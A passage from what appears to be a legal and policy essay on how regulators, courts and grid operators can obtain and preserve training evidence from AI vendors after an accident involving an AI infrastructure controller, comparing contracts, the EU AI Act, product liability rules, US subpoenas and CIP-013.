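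A subpoena works well for obtaining a document that exists, such as the raters' instructions, but it is less certain to make a company create new evidence. Requiring the vendor to retrain a model without some of its data is closer to ordering an experiment, and the vendor would probably contest it. A contract that already described the test would avoid this dispute.

CIP-013, a standard on cybersecurity risks in the supply chain, requires grid companies to have a plan for buying equipment and software for their more important control systems. The plan must address matters such as whether suppliers report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, and how the company checks that software is genuine and unaltered. The software checks could help investigators identify what was running at the time of an accident.

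However, CIP-013 binds the grid company, not the vendor. The company must carry out its plan, but the standard explicitly excludes contract terms and the vendor's performance of them from that requirement. The standard is also about security, so a model that gives bad advice on hot days but that nobody has attacked might not count as vulnerable. A regulator could extend the standard to cover preservation of evidence and notice of harmful behaviour, which would give every grid company the same reason to ask for those clauses.

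### A vendor abroad, a trade secret and a deleted log

Each of these powers can fail if the vendor is in another country, claims the information is secret, or no longer has it.

| Source of the duty | Vendor abroad | Trade-secret claim | Deleted logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Works if the chosen court or arbitrator can enforce its decision against the vendor | The parties can agree on confidential access in advance | The operator may win damages, but not the logs |
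| AI Act: agreement between provider and supplier | Depends on the contract and on the authority's reach | The agreement should not compromise trade secrets | No help unless the agreement required the vendor to keep them |
| AI Act: Commission's powers | Reach any vendor that supplies a model in the EU | The Commission can see the material but must protect it | A fine is possible if the vendor had to keep the record |
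| Product Liability Directive | The claimant may be able to sue an importer or representative in the EU | The court can restrict who sees the evidence | The claimant may still benefit from a presumption |
| US subpoena | Reaches as far as US courts have power over the vendor | The agency can obtain the record but faces limits on publishing it | There is nothing to produce |
| CIP-013 | Binds only the grid company | Gives no power to compel disclosure | Gives no power to recover them |

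The AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A vendor outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, who must hold its technical documentation for the authorities. This gives the AI Office somebody to contact, but the training data and checkpoints will usually remain abroad. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict the model's sale, which would matter more to vendors with many European customers.

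Trade secrets rarely bar disclosure outright, because courts and authorities can usually order it and limit who sees the result. It is harder to determine whether the people who need the information may receive it. If the AI Office learned that the raters' comparisons had caused the fault but could not describe them publicly, it could still issue a warning that names the model version and the dangerous conditions. A utility could act on that warning without knowing what the vendor's files contain. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) does not by itself provide a legal basis for sending information to an authority or a third party in place of the customer, and suggests that official guidance or model contract terms could create a way to do so.

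Deletion is the most serious of these problems. US courts can punish a company that destroys electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. But a vendor that deleted its raters' comparisons under its ordinary retention policy two years before the accident would normally have done nothing wrong. The AI Act also does not require the vendor to keep every checkpoint and the order of the training data in case of an accident. A contract signed before training ends could require this, but most operators buy a model later, when some of the records may already be gone.

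### Disclosure for safety and disclosure for liability

Safety investigators and courts may want the same record for different purposes. Investigators want the vendor's engineers to volunteer their suspicions, including those that later prove wrong. But in a lawsuit, a written suspicion can serve as evidence that the vendor knew about a danger, so the vendor's lawyers will probably advise the engineers to write less.

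US transport law deals with this by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. Litigants can generally still use the factual reports of the board's investigators. Under the same rule, people injured in the line A case could use the replay results and the count of the raters' comparisons, but not the board's conclusions about the probable cause.

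Sharing the test results with both sides but keeping the board's conclusions out of court seems a reasonable compromise. Some victims' lawyers will object that this protects the vendor, since the board may be the only body with the expertise to interpret the facts. The objection has more weight for models than for trains, because fewer independent experts can rerun a training stage. But if the board's conclusions could go to a jury, vendors would have good reason to contest each test and to answer only what a court had ordered.

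Schnurr proposes an industry database of AI incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with safeguards for trade secrets. It would be most useful if vendors also had to report near misses. If a controller proposed an unsafe opening and the staff refused it, there would be no victim or lawsuit, but the incident could reveal the same fault as the August accident.

### Whether liability after the event is enough

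The threat of damages can discourage vendors from doing the research that would prevent accidents. A company that looks for risks may create evidence that its product caused harm and that it knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan, who broadly defends using negligence law against AI developers, therefore argues that negligence law alone is not enough to make vendors investigate their own models. Some people nevertheless think that the threat of damages is enough, and that special duties to disclose are unnecessary.

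Some invented figures show how this affects record-keeping. Suppose a vendor facing a $50 million claim would lose with probability 0.4 if it still had its raters' comparisons, and with probability 0.2 if it had deleted them. Keeping them raises its expected loss by

$$(0.4 - 0.2)\times \$50\text{ million} = \$10\text{ million}$$

If the court presumed a defect whenever the comparisons were missing, and the vendor then lost with probability 0.7, keeping them would reduce its expected loss by $15 million. A presumption can therefore reverse the vendor's incentive to delete them. But the disclosure rule in the Product Liability Directive covers only evidence the defendant has, so a vendor that deleted the comparisons long before the claim might avoid the presumption tied to that rule, and the claimant would have to rely on a different one.

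The threat of damages also weakens when a company cannot pay them. Ramakrishnan considers catastrophes that would bankrupt even the largest AI developers. A local blackout is unlikely to do that, but it could bankrupt a small contractor that fine-tuned the controller. Such a contractor might have $2 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage. A $50,000 test that halves the risk would save society $250,000 on average, but it would save the contractor only $10,000 because the contractor cannot lose more than it owns. The contractor therefore has no financial reason to run the test.

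Supporters of liability reply that lawsuits can expose evidence that public bodies miss, as the Toyota litigation did with the monitoring chip's code. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have also helped start car recalls, and reports that families suing OpenAI have alleged that the company cut its safety testing short.

Another proposal is stricter liability. Weil, a legal scholar whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, argues that developers should pay for the harm their models cause even if they were not careless. An injured person would then not have to prove that a particular omission, such as a missing safety test, caused the accident, which is very hard to do when the model is opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear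 malfunction. He argues that strict liability could make the evidence problem worse, because proof that a model caused harm would cost the company more.

An inference of carelessness and the directive's presumption of a defect both let a court decide a case without knowing what went wrong in training. Whichever view is right about compensation, neither rule would give safety investigators the explanation they need.

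Legislatures could also raise the damages owed by developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or that do not employ independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan considers these options worthwhile but doubts they would be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks before harm occurs and let independent parties check that they do. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now thinks they are emerging.

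A much narrower duty would help for infrastructure controllers. A law could require any vendor that sells a model for this use to keep its training records while the model is in service and, after an accident, to preserve the version involved. Schnurr warns that vendors may withdraw from high-risk uses if they find their duties uncertain or excessive, and that society would then lose valuable applications. A utility's loss would depend on how much better the closed model is than the alternatives.
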